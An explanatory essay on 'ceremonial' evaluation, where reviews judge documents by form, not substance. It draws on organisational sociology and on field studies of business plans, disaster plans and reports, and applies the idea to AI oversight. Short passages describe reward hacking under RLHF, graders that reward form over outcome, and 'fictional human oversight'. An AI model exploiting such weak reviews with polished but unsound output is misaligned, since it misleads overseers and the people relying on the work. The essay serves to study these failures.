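# Which tasks let plausible AI output pass because their evaluation is ceremonial

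## What makes an evaluation ceremonial

Organisations produce many documents that need approval, such as emergency plans, risk assessments, audit files and progress reports. Since the 1970s sociologists have argued that approval often depends much more on whether a document looks the way it should than on whether it is right. This argument now applies to AI systems too, because they can write a convincing plan or report in minutes, and their errors will go unnoticed if nobody checks whether the content is true.

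Suppose a firm stores solvents in a warehouse and must by law have an emergency plan. The safety manager adapts one from a sister site. It is forty pages long and includes a hazard list, an evacuation map, telephone numbers, a training schedule and a signature. A county officer checks that every required heading is there and that the signature is recent, then approves the plan and files it. But the assembly point on the map is now under an extension the firm built two years ago, and the night-time emergency number belongs to a man who has retired. Anyone who walked round the site with the plan would find both faults within an hour, but nobody does, and nobody at the firm or the county is worse off unless there is a fire.

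The county officer's approval counts as oversight, which generally means supervision by people who can find out what is happening and can stop or change it. For high-risk AI systems, *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, consolidated text) requires that the people in charge be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and halt it. On paper the officer has similar powers, since he could have refused the plan. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to judge independently. The officer lacks only the incentive, because he has no reason to look.

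A document's form is what a reader can judge from the page alone, such as its parts, tone, length and whether it cites anything. Its substance is whether its claims are true and whether what it proposes would work. A document is well-formed if it has the parts, tone, length and references its genre calls for, even if it is wrong, and sound if its substance is right. The warehouse plan is well-formed but unsound. Hill (2026) makes the same distinction in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, an essay on what happens when machine evaluation becomes cheap. He observes that a system can verify that a document contains its required fields without establishing that the underlying evidence is adequate.

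An evaluation is ceremonial when its verdict depends on form and procedure, and nobody involved needs it to depend on substance. The adjective comes from Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), which argued that organisations living by accepted rules tend to turn inspection into ritual. The people who work in the warehouse badly need a plan that works, but they don't count as involved, because they take no part in the review and the officer does not answer to them. Their need therefore has no effect on what he does.

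### Measuring the difference a review makes

Whether a review responds to substance is something an experimenter can measure. Define its sensitivity as

sensitivity = P(pass | sound) − P(pass | well-formed but unsound)

that is, the share of sound documents that pass minus the share of well-formed but unsound documents that pass. The measure is this report's own, in the sense that organisational researchers do not use it; the arithmetic is old. It is the same as Youden's J, a statistic from 1950 for judging diagnostic tests. (Medical statisticians use "sensitivity" for the first term alone, so readers from that field should take care.) A score of 1 means the reviewer is always right. At 0, as the commentary *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* puts it for medical tests, the result provides "no overall information". A score below 0 means that unsound work passes more often than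 sound work.

Suppose a reviewer receives 100 sound plans and 100 well-formed but unsound ones, and passes 95 of the sound plans and 93 of the unsound. Sensitivity is 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02, and with only 100 plans on each side, a gap that small could easily be luck. A pass raises the chance that a randomly picked plan is sound from 50% to 95 in 188, or 50.5%.

The reviewer passed 188 of 200 plans, or 94%, but that rate is not a measure of the review's quality. A flawless reviewer would also pass 94% if 188 of the plans were sound, and so would a clerk who rejected twelve at random without reading them. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that when people approve most of an AI system's outputs unchanged, the system may be performing well or the review may be ceremonial, and the approval figures alone are not enough to tell which.

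Comparing the pass rate across offices or years doesn't make it informative either. If a share x of the plans is sound, this reviewer's pass rate is 0.95x + 0.93(1 − x), or 0.93 + 0.02x. The pass rate would be 94.6% in a county where 80% of plans are sound and 93.6% in one where 30% are, so a gap of fifty percentage points shrinks to one. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to choose AI graders, derives the general rule that the measured difference between two sources of work equals the real difference multiplied by J, which is 0.02 here.

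The share of correct verdicts is a poor alternative to J because it depends on how common bad work is. If 95% of plans are sound, a reviewer who approves everything is right 95% of the time but has a sensitivity of zero. The same problem arises in professional grading. Collot and colleagues describe two graders looking for safety violations in 1,000 AI responses, 8.3% of which were violations. The stricter grader caught 76% of the violations and raised false alarms on about 15% of the harmless responses, while the more lenient one caught 57% and raised false alarms on about 8%. The lenient grader had the higher share of correct verdicts (0.90 to 0.85), even though the strict grader had the higher J (0.61 to 0.49).

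The measure gives equal weight to both kinds of error, although passing a useless evacuation plan is presumably worse than sending a good one back for revision. It also requires somebody to know in advance which documents are unsound. In practice that usually means planting errors in documents and counting how many the reviewers find, which is one of the indicators Kasneci and Kasneci recommend for detecting fictional oversight. The unsound documents also have to be well-formed. If they were untidy, a reviewer who looked only at headings and signatures would reject many of them and appear to be judging substance.

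### Two reasons a review can fail to discriminate

Low sensitivity can come from low checkability, where a competent person could not easily and reliably tell whether the work is right. It can also come from low demand for checking, where neither the evaluator nor anyone the evaluator answers to loses much if unsound work passes. The two problems need different remedies, and a document can have both.

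Meyer and Rowan note that customers and governments can inspect every car a manufacturer sells, while a high school graduate is much harder to discredit. They add that accrediting agencies tend to accept credentials and vague goals at face value. In other cases, people very much want to check the work but cannot. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a recent example. A developer who must judge whether a very capable new AI model is safe cannot put it where it could do serious harm and watch. The developer has to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on other models, and then decide how much weight to give it.

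| | High demand for checking | Low demand for checking |
|---|---|---|
| High checkability | A new car's brakes: anyone can test them, and the maker pays if they fail | The warehouse plan: an hour on site would expose its faults, and no one at the county gains by going |
| Low checkability | A judgement that a very capable AI model is safe to release: an error could be disastrous, and no direct test exists | A college's statement to its accreditor that its graduates think critically: hard to test, and the accreditor does not need to know |

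Only the evaluations in the right-hand column are ceremonial. Reviewers of an AI safety assessment may pass unsound work as often as the county officer does, but unlike the officer, they would be alarmed to find out.

The two causes can look identical from outside, since both produce a stack of approvals. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the evaluator would use an easy, reliable checker if offered one, and act on the result. A developer assessing a dangerous model would do so at once, so the obstacle there is checkability. The county officer could already check by walking for an hour but doesn't, so the obstacle there is a lack of demand. The college and its accreditor wouldn't use a checker either, but they also don't have one, so even if they wanted the truth, someone would still have to invent the test.

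Acting on the result is essential to the test. An officer who ran the checker, attached its printout to the plan and approved the plan regardless would only have added a document to the file. "Cheap" also has to cover more than running the check. Hill points out that somebody must also assemble the evidence, set the criteria, route the results and deal with the exceptions. An evaluator who turns down a free tool may be avoiding that labour, or may doubt that the tool works. Refusal is good evidence of low demand only when the whole process takes little money or labour and the evaluator believes the results.

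Hill's hypothesis follows the same logic. He expects organisations to evaluate much more as machine evaluation gets cheaper, for instance by checking every transaction instead of a tenth of them, but only where "latent demand" for evaluation is substantial and other costs do not outweigh the saving. He has no data on this and leaves it for others to test. Still, it is hard to see why a lower price would make organisations want answers that they did not want at the higher one. Demand also depends on who is offered the checker. The warehouse's insurer might accept one that the county declines, and if the county were accountable to the insurer, demand at the county would rise.

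### What ceremonial evaluation is not

A ceremonial reviewer can be careful, ticking off every heading and returning any plan with a missing signature, and still learn nothing about the site the plan describes. A careless reviewer, by contrast, falls short of a standard that someone would enforce if they noticed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as relying on automated systems without sufficient scrutiny. This bias can make a ceremonial review worse, but the county officer would have passed the warehouse plan whether a person or an AI had written it.

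Fraud requires someone who knows the truth and hides it. Nobody in the warehouse case has to be lying, and Meyer and Rowan insist that the good faith ceremony generates is "in no way fraudulent".

A ceremonial evaluation may never have measured substance, and it can fail even when nobody is trying to game it. Goodhart's law describes a different failure, in which a measure that used to work stops measuring well once it becomes a target, as when a school raises its test scores by drilling pupils on the test.

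### Terms from AI

A language model is a program that has learned to write, translate and summarise from very large amounts of text. Developers refine such models partly through reinforcement learning, in which they reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones so that the model produces more of what was rewarded. For some work, such as mathematical proofs, the reward can come from an objective check of correctness. Strategy papers and emergency plans usually have no such check, so developers use human approval instead.

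Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on human approval, roughly as follows. People rate or compare a model's answers, and developers use those ratings to build a second model, the reward model, which predicts how people would rate new answers. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that the reward model only approximates what people prefer. If training optimises too hard against it, the predicted score can keep rising while real preference levels off or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the problem more generally. For a prompt x and an output y, developers want to maximise a true objective r\*(x, y)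 that they cannot observe, so they train on a substitute r̃(x, y) built from human ratings, AI ratings or automatic checks. The problem arises when the substitute ranks outputs differently from the true objective.

When an evaluation is used to train a model, its sensitivity is the extra reward the model gets for being right. Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 each time the reviewer from the numerical example passes its plan. A sound plan earns 0.95 on average and a well-formed but unsound plan earns 0.93, so the whole incentive to be right is 0.02. If the same reviewer reliably rejects plans with missing sections, the incentive to be well-formed is many times larger.

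Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers also use automated graders, which are language models that score another model's output. Graders of either kind often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria, and can apply it faithfully even when it leaves out what matters. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses a grader's false-pass rate to gauge how far the grader has slipped "toward rewarding form over outcome". That rate corresponds to the second term of the sensitivity formula. It is not enough on its own to judge a grader, since one that failed everything would have a false-pass rate of zero.

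Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI on work they cannot reliably judge unaided. Bowkis and colleagues explain why such methods are needed by distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria, and experts agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, though people judge some of them well, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. On what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, human judgement is also systematically flawed. Human approval of this work does not show that it is correct, and training on approval favours the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Proposed remedies include splitting a hard judgement into parts that people can assess more easily and having two AI systems debate a claim in front of a human judge. Both aim to make work easier to check, and both assume there is an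 evaluator who would use the answer.

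## Why organisations judge some documents by their form

Reviewing a document takes time, yet the county officer's approval of the warehouse plan gives the county no information it wants. Researchers still start from the explanation for such arrangements that John Meyer and Brian Rowan, two sociologists at Stanford, offered in 1977. Field researchers had kept finding organisations where staff broke the rules, nobody carried out decisions, and inspections were too vague to coordinate anything. These findings conflicted with the prevailing view that organisations have plans, procedures and departments because these are the most efficient way to coordinate complicated work. Meyer and Rowan wanted to explain why organisations have formal structures even where those structures do not work. Their paper offers reasoning and examples, many from schools and hospitals, but no data of its own, so its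 standing depends on what others have found since.

### From accepted rules to decoupling

An organisation's formal structure consists of the departments, job titles, policies, programmes and goals it has on paper. Laws, professions, universities and public opinion shape much of this structure by setting what a properly run organisation should have, such as a personnel office, a safety department or an emergency plan, and managers put the expected parts in place. Meyer and Rowan call the beliefs behind these parts "myths" because people take the parts' usefulness for granted, whatever they do in a particular organisation. A myth in this sense can be true, and a safety department may well prevent accidents.

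Organisations benefit from adopting the expected parts whether or not those parts work. According to Proposition 3 of the paper, organisations that adopt them gain legitimacy, and with it resources and better odds of survival. Those that don't can look negligent and may face higher insurance premiums or lawsuits. In one of the paper's examples, the econometric analysis attached to a corporate plan reassures investors and customers "though no one may read, understand, or believe" it. If the plan fails, the managers can point to the analysis as proof that they acted prudently. The warehouse plan is useful to the firm in the same way from the day the county files it.

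The adopted rules then clash with daily work because they are too general to fit every case. A bus company must run its required routes even if the buses are empty, and a compulsory curriculum may not suit the children in a particular class. Rules from different sources also contradict one another. An organisation could refuse the rules, but it would lose support. It could shut itself off from outsiders, but they would eventually tire of dealing with it. It could admit that its structure doesn't fit its work, or promise to reform, but either would discredit its current structure.

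Most organisations choose an easier option called decoupling, in which they keep their formal structure but let the actual work diverge from it. Under Proposition 4, organisations do this wherever close control would expose conflicts and reduce their legitimacy. Managers delegate work to professionals without closely supervising them. Goals become vague, and figures on results are no longer visible. In the paper's words, "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." Staff solve practical problems informally, sometimes by breaking the rules that the organisation displays to outsiders.

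As a result, organisations in the same field come to look alike on paper while they differ widely in practice. If every warehouse in the county copies its plan from the same accepted model, the plans will resemble one another however different the sites are, and a reviewer who looks only at form will have almost no basis for judging them.

### The logic of confidence

Decoupling is stable only while nobody measures the gap between formal structure and actual work, as a serious inspection would. Inspection also causes offence, since it implies somebody may not be doing their job. Proposition 6 is therefore that institutionalised organisations, meaning those that depend on conforming to accepted rules, try to minimise inspection and evaluation. Modern societies expect some inspection, so the inspection that remains tends to become ceremonial.

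People replace inspection with what Meyer and Rowan call the logic of confidence, the assumption that everyone else is acting competently and in good faith. Three habits protect this assumption. The paper takes them from Erving Goffman, a sociologist who studied how people save one another from embarrassment. Avoidance means staying away from places where awkward facts would come up, as when the county officer never visits the warehouse. Discretion means not raising a subject, so he doesn't ask when anyone last rang the night-time number. Overlooking means noticing something odd and letting it pass. The paper's Proposition 5 is that the more an organisation's structure comes from accepted beliefs, the more elaborately its members display confidence and satisfaction.

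Outsiders may go along with this, even though a regulator could in principle gain by catching people out, because regulators, accreditors and boards of trustees are usually organisations of the same kind, with superiors who expect to see approved plans on file. Meyer and Rowan argue that such bodies find it safer to rely on categories than to inspect. Classing a college as accredited settles how an accreditor should treat it, while testing the graduates may reveal something the accreditor then has to act on. So demand for checking can be low at every level of supervision, with each office satisfied by the approval of the office below.

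The paper also describes evaluators who want to find fault. In the 1970s the US federal government paid for research into whether social programmes worked, but it usually evaluated programmes run by state, local or private bodies and seldom those entirely under its own control. Meyer and Rowan read this as partly an attempt to weaken rival authorities. If they are right, searching reviews are more likely where the reviewer would benefit from bad news.

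### Which organisations can live on form

Meyer and Rowan describe a continuum from organisations that survive by being efficient to those that survive because people have confidence in them. Producers whose customers can judge the output are at the efficient end. Schools, research units and government offices are at the other, because their output is hard to appraise. Most organisations are somewhere between, and even a car manufacturer has departments whose contribution to the cars nobody can calculate.

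Easy comparison can greatly reduce the need for supervision, as an example from the management scholar William Ouchi suggests. *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) describes a company's parts division where 22 people bought about 100,000 different items a year from about 3,000 manufacturers. Storing and shipping these items took a warehouse staff of about 1,400, including roughly 150 managers. The buyers could do much of their evaluation by comparing prices from competing suppliers, but the warehouse foremen had no such comparison and had to watch people work.

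Ouchi then asked what managers can check. They can measure the result of the work, or they can watch the work itself, but watching helps only if they understand how the work leads to the result. This gives four situations, depending on whether managers can measure the result and whether they understand how the work produces it.

| | Managers understand how the work produces the result | Managers do not understand this |
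|---|---|---|
| They can measure the result | The Apollo moon programme: controllers can check every step, and the capsule either returns or doesn't | A fashion boutique: nobody can write rules for choosing dresses, but sales and markdowns show who chooses well |
| They cannot readily measure the result | A tin-can plant: if the machines and workers follow the right steps, the cans will be right | A company research laboratory: no rules lead to discoveries, and a discovery's value may take fifty years to appear |

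Neither kind of checking works in the laboratory, so Ouchi expects organisations to rely on ritual there. They recruit people with long professional training and reward conduct the profession respects, such as publishing papers and attending its meetings. He calls this clan control because it depends on shared values rather than the prices or rules that other systems use.

The grid maps how easily work can be checked. It shows that some organisations at the ceremonial end, unlike the laboratory, do work that could be checked easily, which Meyer and Rowan's continuum tends to obscure. Much of the warehouse plan, like the tin cans, is easy to check, because an hour on site would expose its faults, but the county treats it like basic research.

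Meyer and Rowan caution that an organisation's place on the continuum depends on how the organisation and the people around it define its product, and that they can change this definition. In their account, American schools once gave fairly specific training, which officials judged by strict standards of efficiency. Schools later offered a vaguer service, which officials judged by certificates, and outsiders lost some of their right to inspect. Definitions can also become more specific when somebody clarifies the standards.

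The paper puts this more strongly than it needs to when it claims that the technical properties of outputs do not exist in a form that anyone could discover empirically. Social convention does determine whether an emergency plan counts as a filed document or a working arrangement. But whether somebody answers the emergency number at night does not depend on that convention, and a county that changed its mind about what plans are for could find out by calling.

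### Policies that nobody follows and policies that do not work

Meyer and Rowan wrote about a gap between what an organisation says it does and what it does. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, called this policy–practice decoupling, where an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. They argued that a different gap, means–ends decoupling, had become more common and more consequential. In this case the organisation carries out the policy, but the policy does little for its stated purpose.

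Suppose the warehouse plan requires every worker to watch a fire-safety video each year. If the firm never shows the video but files the attendance sheets anyway, that is policy–practice decoupling. Now suppose the firm shows the video to every worker on schedule and records attendance accurately. If people who have watched it leave a burning building no faster than people who haven't, there is still the second gap, between the practice and its purpose, even though everybody has been honest.

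Each gap corresponds to a way in which a well-formed document can be unsound. A compliance report may misstate what people did, or it may describe their actions accurately but wrongly claim that those actions help. The standard remedy for the first fault is to check that staff follow the policy. This check does not detect the second fault, because staff are following the policy even though it does not help. Detecting that fault takes evidence about results, such as timed evacuations with and without the training, and for many policies such evidence is expensive or does not exist.

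Bromley and Powell connect the shift to growing pressure on organisations to be accountable and transparent, and to make their practices match their policies. When it is unclear how an activity contributes to its intended goal, they expect monitoring it to complicate internal structures, make reform endless, and divert money and time from the organisation's main purpose. On this view, a campaign against policies that exist only on paper could bring practice into line with policy and still leave a great deal of well-documented activity that achieves little.

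Some scholars have wondered whether the word "decoupling" should cover both gaps. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, call policy–practice decoupling the "classic" notion, and their title questions the link between the newer usage and the original theory. The worry is reasonable, because Meyer and Rowan's mechanism needs people who avoid looking, whereas a policy can fail its purpose simply because nobody yet knows what would work. Such failure is ordinary in Ouchi's laboratory, for instance. It becomes ceremonial only when the people who approve the policy would not change their verdict if they learned that it failed. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) argues that researchers on corporate responsibility should move from asking whether companies implement their programmes to asking how the programmes affect society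 and the environment.

### Unread reports and audits of controls

Decision-makers also collect documents that they never use. Martha Feldman and James March described the habit in *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981), which Eight to Late's management blog post *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012) summarises and quotes. Feldman and March found organisations whose members "ask for reports and do not read them". Some acted first and received the information afterwards. If they had gathered information in order to decide, they would have collected what was relevant and read it before choosing.

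Organisations can leave information unused for several reasons unrelated to ceremony. People can absorb only so much of it. Those who gather information are often not those who use it, and may care more about volume than relevance. Managers expect others to criticise their decisions with hindsight, so they collect more than they need. Interested parties may slant the information they supply, which gives readers a reason to discount it. Some records exist for surveillance and matter only when something goes wrong.

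Feldman and March thought these explanations were incomplete. In a culture that admires rational decisions, commissioning a report also signals that the decision-maker is competent and going about things properly. Eight to Late adds that more information makes the decision more credible, if it is presented attractively. Length then becomes part of a document's form, so the warehouse plan's forty pages help it through the county office regardless of how much of it a worker could use in a fire.

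*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, explains how reviewers can work hard without assessing the substance of what they review. Power argued that auditors of large organisations lack the resources to examine the work directly, so they examine the organisation's own systems for controlling it. An auditor of a hospital might ask whether it has a procedure for reviewing patient complaints, who signs the reviews, and whether the signatures are up to date. The hospital can pass without the auditor learning anything about the care. It also has a reason to produce records that make it easy to audit, and it can produce more of them without changing the care.

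Proposition 6, that organisations minimise inspection, seems to conflict with the growth of auditing in Britain during the 1980s and 1990s. Power's account reduces the conflict, because if the new inspections mostly examined systems of control, an organisation could welcome any number of them without exposing its work. Power also saw that audit can have the opposite effect to decoupling and reshape the work, as professionals begin to do what is easy to document. Such cases are hard to explain with a theory in which paperwork and practice separate.

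### Deliberate and unplanned gaps

Meyer and Rowan describe an arrangement that suits everyone, in which outsiders choose not to check. Later writers on corporate strategy often described deception, in which powerful chief executives announced policies they did not intend to carry out. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, tested how well each account fits. Between 2005 and 2007, they and their collaborators interviewed 169 executives of 17 multinational companies and 190 outsiders, including campaigners, regulators, unions and customer groups. They matched the companies by industry in pairs and threes, each with one company that carried out its social-responsibility policies consistently and at least one that did not.

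On paper the companies were almost indistinguishable. All 17 mentioned social benefit in their mission statements, published ethical codes, and reported at least partly under the guidelines of the Global Reporting Initiative, which sets standards for sustainability reports. Sixteen had joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary set of principles whose signatories monitor themselves. The exception, called SMART in the study, was among the seven companies with the best record of implementation. A reviewer who passed only companies with all four credentials would have passed six of those seven and all ten of the others. That is a sensitivity of about −0.14, but the sample is small and hand-picked, so the figure illustrates the problem rather than estimating its size.

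The interviews also give some evidence of how outsiders judge companies. Crilly and colleagues compared outsiders' scores for companies' social performance with those of Innovest, a rating agency with access to better data. In banking and food, outsiders were consistently too generous and justified their scores by citing frameworks such as the Global Compact. In mining and energy, they could not, on average, tell good performers from bad. They had the most information in chemicals, where emissions data are public, and in high technology. Many of these outsiders wanted to know the truth, so their errors seem to reflect difficulty checking companies' performance more than a lack of interest in it. One community group representative talked to companies about head-office policies but said, "I don't dare to think about the implementation".

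To find out why companies decoupled, the researchers scored each one from 0 to 1 on four conditions. The two external conditions were how easily companies in the industry could hide what they did and how far outsiders agreed on what companies should do. The two internal ones were whether executives saw social responsibility mainly as an opportunity and whether they agreed on what it meant. The researchers then used software to compare the companies and look for combinations of conditions that reliably accompanied decoupling.

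The researchers found two such combinations of conditions. In the first, executives disagreed about what responsibility required, saw it mainly as a way to reduce risk, and worked in an industry where concealment was easy. The researchers call the result evasive decoupling, and their interviews suggested it was deliberate. One of these companies ran its responsibility programme from the communications department. In the second, outsiders made conflicting demands and executives disagreed among themselves, but the researchers found little sign of intent. Head offices adopted policies sincerely, regional managers interpreted them in their own ways, and practices that worked in one place did not transfer to another. An environmental campaigner who had visited one company's factories in China thought that even its headquarters lacked information about conditions there.

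A head office in that position can sign a false report in good faith, and checking whether the people who wrote it were honest would not reveal the error. Crilly and colleagues call this emergent decoupling. It also makes a gap between an organisation's documents and its practice weaker evidence that the documents were ceremonial, since the gap may instead exist because coordinating thousands of people in dozens of countries is hard.

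The companies that did carry out their policies are also hard to reconcile with Proposition 4, but for a different reason. At the one called NUCLEUS, an executive recalled that the company had treated people decently for years and wrote this down as a policy only when it had to report. Outside pressure produced the document, but it matched what the company was already doing. At SMART, the founder's values seem to have helped keep practice in line with policy. Strong agreement inside a company can evidently do this even when outsiders disagree about what they want.

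By the study's own measure, the two combinations cover only 58% of the decoupling in the sample. RESOURCE and EXCAVATION, two companies in the same industry, had identical scores on all four conditions, yet only EXCAVATION implemented its policies thoroughly, so the difference must come from something the researchers did not score. The agencies' ratings, which guided the choice of companies, also partly reflected how visible social responsibility was in company documents, although the researchers reduced this problem by checking the ratings against interviews and internal records. The study is good evidence that both kinds of decoupling exist, but weak evidence of how common either is.

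### The defence of ceremony

Meyer and Rowan suggest that decoupled organisations may do better in the long run than ones that police every task, though they take no position on whether decoupled organisations are effective overall. They reason that confidence creates obligations. People whose colleagues publicly assume they are competent have a reputation to keep up, so they commit themselves to "making things work out backstage". For example, a nurse whom nobody inspects may stay late to sort out a muddle in the drug orders because her colleagues trust her to.

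Ouchi reaches a similar conclusion by considering the harm that measurement can do. Managers who insist on measuring work they cannot measure well will reward whatever is countable, and the organisation may decline as a result. He describes eager young managers who see no controls in a workplace, install some, and interfere with ceremonies that were already working. Close monitoring can also alienate people, who then do only what the rules require and need still more monitoring.

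Both defences have force where results are hard to measure and the people are committed, but they do little to justify judging documents by their form. The rituals Ouchi describes select and train people over many years, and he argues that well-chosen people will then do good work unobserved. He concedes that such a group can drift far off course before anyone corrects it, and that it copes badly with high turnover. Approving a forty-page plan doesn't select or train anyone. The approval is harmless if a conscientious safety manager has walked the site anyway, but the manager in the warehouse case adapted another site's plan, and nobody did other work to make up for it.

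### What would count against the theory

The theory risks explaining any result, because rare inspections can be taken as evidence that institutionalised organisations minimise inspection, and frequent ones as evidence that inspection is ceremonial. Using the continuum carries a similar risk of circularity, since anyone who places an organisation at the ceremonial end because nobody inspects it closely cannot then count the lack of inspection as a successful prediction. A fair test has to use some other fact to place the organisation, such as whether its income depends on results, before looking at how reviewers behave.

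In one of the tests Meyer and Rowan proposed, researchers would show banks business plans that were identical except that some included econometric projections, and see whether those plans attracted larger loans. Larger loans would be weak evidence that banks judge plans by their form, because a bank might sensibly lend more to a firm whose projections contained useful information. The experiment also needs plans whose projections are professionally presented but wrong in ways a loan officer could detect. The banks would be responding to substance if only the sound projections increased the loans, and to form if both kinds increased them equally.

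The test could be extended to any document review by planting easily detectable errors in plans and sending them to offices where nobody loses if a bad plan passes. The theory predicts that reviewers' sensitivity to these errors would be near zero. If they regularly caught the errors and rejected the plans, the theory would be seriously undermined, because they would be judging substance without any of the pressures that are supposed to make people do so. Professional pride might explain a few such reviewers, but if it explained most of them, demand for checking would be a poor guide to where unsound work gets through.

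Evidence from changes over time could be just as damaging. If an organisation's place on the continuum depends on what people around it demand, then giving reviewers a reason to care should change their verdicts even when the documents stay the same. Some inspection regimes have become real checks after their rules changed. But if reviewers stood to lose heavily from passing unsound plans, had the time and skill to find the faults, and still approved the plans as before, then low demand could not have been what made the reviews ceremonial.

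## Field studies of plans, reports and compliance documents

### Business plans

Meyer and Rowan suggested testing whether banks lend more to firms whose business plans include econometric projections. Kirsch, Goldfarb and Gera (2009), in *Form or Substance*, asked a similar question about venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies. Their study was observational and used the paper records of an investment firm in the north-eastern United States, which stopped taking requests in 2002 and gave the records to an archive that one of the researchers ran. The records held 1,063 requests for first-round funding from April 1999 to February 2002. Almost nine in ten came from would-be internet companies, and 718 included a business plan, an executive summary or a formal offering document.

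The firm had invested in none of these companies, so the researchers searched a commercial database for those that later raised money from anyone, and found only 58. For each kind of information, such as the size of the management team, they checked whether companies that included it in their plans were more likely to raise money, and whether the details made a difference among the companies that included it. If investors learn about teams from plans, both should be true, because founders with a good team will describe it and those with larger teams will do better still. If describing the team is a formality, including a description should help regardless of the team's size. If size matters but describing the team doesn't, investors must be learning the size some other way.

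Companies were no more likely to raise money if their plans were longer or clearer, or had more of the nine standard sections, such as a market analysis and a marketing plan. Sending a plan at all may have helped a little, but that result weakened when the researchers changed the statistical model.

The facts behind the plans mattered slightly more. Companies with larger teams, or with people who had worked at more start-ups, were somewhat more likely to raise money, but leaving these facts out of their documents did not hurt their chances. In a separate check on 93 companies that already had venture capital, past funding predicted further funding about equally well whether the company had reported it or it appeared only in a public database. Investors evidently had other sources, probably including personal contacts. Only one of the 302 requests known to have arrived without an introduction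 raised venture capital from anyone.

Only 31 of the 601 companies in the main analysis that submitted documents raised money, so Kirsch and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect. Because they made so many comparisons, one or two of the weak effects they found may also be due to chance. They had to assume that the plans in the files resembled the ones the eventual investors saw. They also did not score the quality of the business ideas, because after the dot-com crash nobody could have done so without hindsight. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether an investor who read a plan closely could tell a good one from a bad one.

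The study does show that an evaluation can be real even when the document is ceremonial. Venture capitalists lose money when they back a bad company, so they have a strong reason to check, and they seem to have done so by finding out about the founders instead of studying the plan. On this evidence, a more polished plan would not have got a hopeless company funded.

For two years, Honig and Karlsson followed 396 people who were starting businesses (*Institutional forces and the written business plan*, 2004). Outside pressure and imitation of other firms were important predictors of who wrote a plan, but those who wrote one were no more profitable than those who didn't. The same researchers then followed six new firms for five years in *Judging a business by its cover* (Karlsson and Honig, 2009). Some of the founders had felt compelled to produce a plan but never updated it and rarely looked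 at it again.

The larger study has only partly held up. *Revisiting the influence of institutional forces on the written business plan* (2018) re-analysed it and found that formal planning did affect survival, though not profitability. The survival effect is evidence against the view that plans are useless, but it doesn't show that they improve decisions. Meyer and Rowan predicted that organisations with the expected formal parts would survive more often because others would support them. Founders who are serious enough to write a plan may also be slower to give up.

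### Disaster plans

Officials who approve a plan for a nuclear accident may never find out whether it would work. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for rebuilding society after a nuclear war, evacuating huge numbers of people after a reactor accident, and cleaning up very large oil spills.

Clarke recalled for the University of Chicago Press that the idea came to him in Valdez, Alaska, where the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline ends. In the public library he found that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. He later told a man who had worked in the oil industry that the plans "read like fantasy documents", and the phrase became central to his book. A fantasy document is a plan that promises more than the officials and experts behind it could deliver. Clarke argues that such plans cannot succeed but still serve organisations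 and the public as symbols of control. Some planners may believe what they write. Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, calls organisations "very presumptuous and overconfident".

Organisations also have a practical reason to write unrealistic plans. Clarke and Perrow, who examined the Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island, argue that organisations use plans to justify complex systems to themselves and others. An operator who admits that an evacuation could not work has more or less admitted that the plant should not open. Because the plans rest on little or no experience, the organisation also cannot learn from them.

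The planning at Shoreham, though, did not reassure Suffolk County, which decided in 1983 that the area could not be evacuated safely and refused to take part. The finished plant never went into commercial operation. The county's politicians answered to voters who lived near the reactor so, unlike the officer who approved the warehouse plan, they had a reason to ask whether the buses would come.

Fantasy documents are harder to classify than the warehouse plan. An approval is ceremonial to the extent that officials skip checks they could make, and Clarke's cases mix those with checks that nobody could make. Officials would struggle to test a plan for rebuilding society after a nuclear war, because nobody has ever done it. But anyone can count the skimmers and barges in an oil-spill plan and compare their capacity with a tanker's. Clarke also chose disasters close to the limit of what any organisation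 could handle, so his book does not show how common such plans are among ordinary ones.

The same idea may apply to reports written after a disaster. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that official reports on the lessons of a disaster often exist to prove that some authority has "done something", and generally do not address its real causes. He notes that it is hard to test whether anyone learned, which makes the reports hard to contradict. His article offers a theory of why this happens but does not measure how often.

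### Reports and disclosures

In *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?*, Doemeland and Trevino (2014) matched 1,611 World Bank policy reports, published in the financial years 2008 to 2012, with download records from the Bank's website. Nobody had downloaded 517 of them (32%). About 13% had at least 250 downloads, and the most popular, on Vietnam, had 2,955. Of the 1,201 reports the researchers could trace in Google Scholar, 1,054 (88%) had no citations, compared with nearly 30% of the Bank's research publications in an earlier study.

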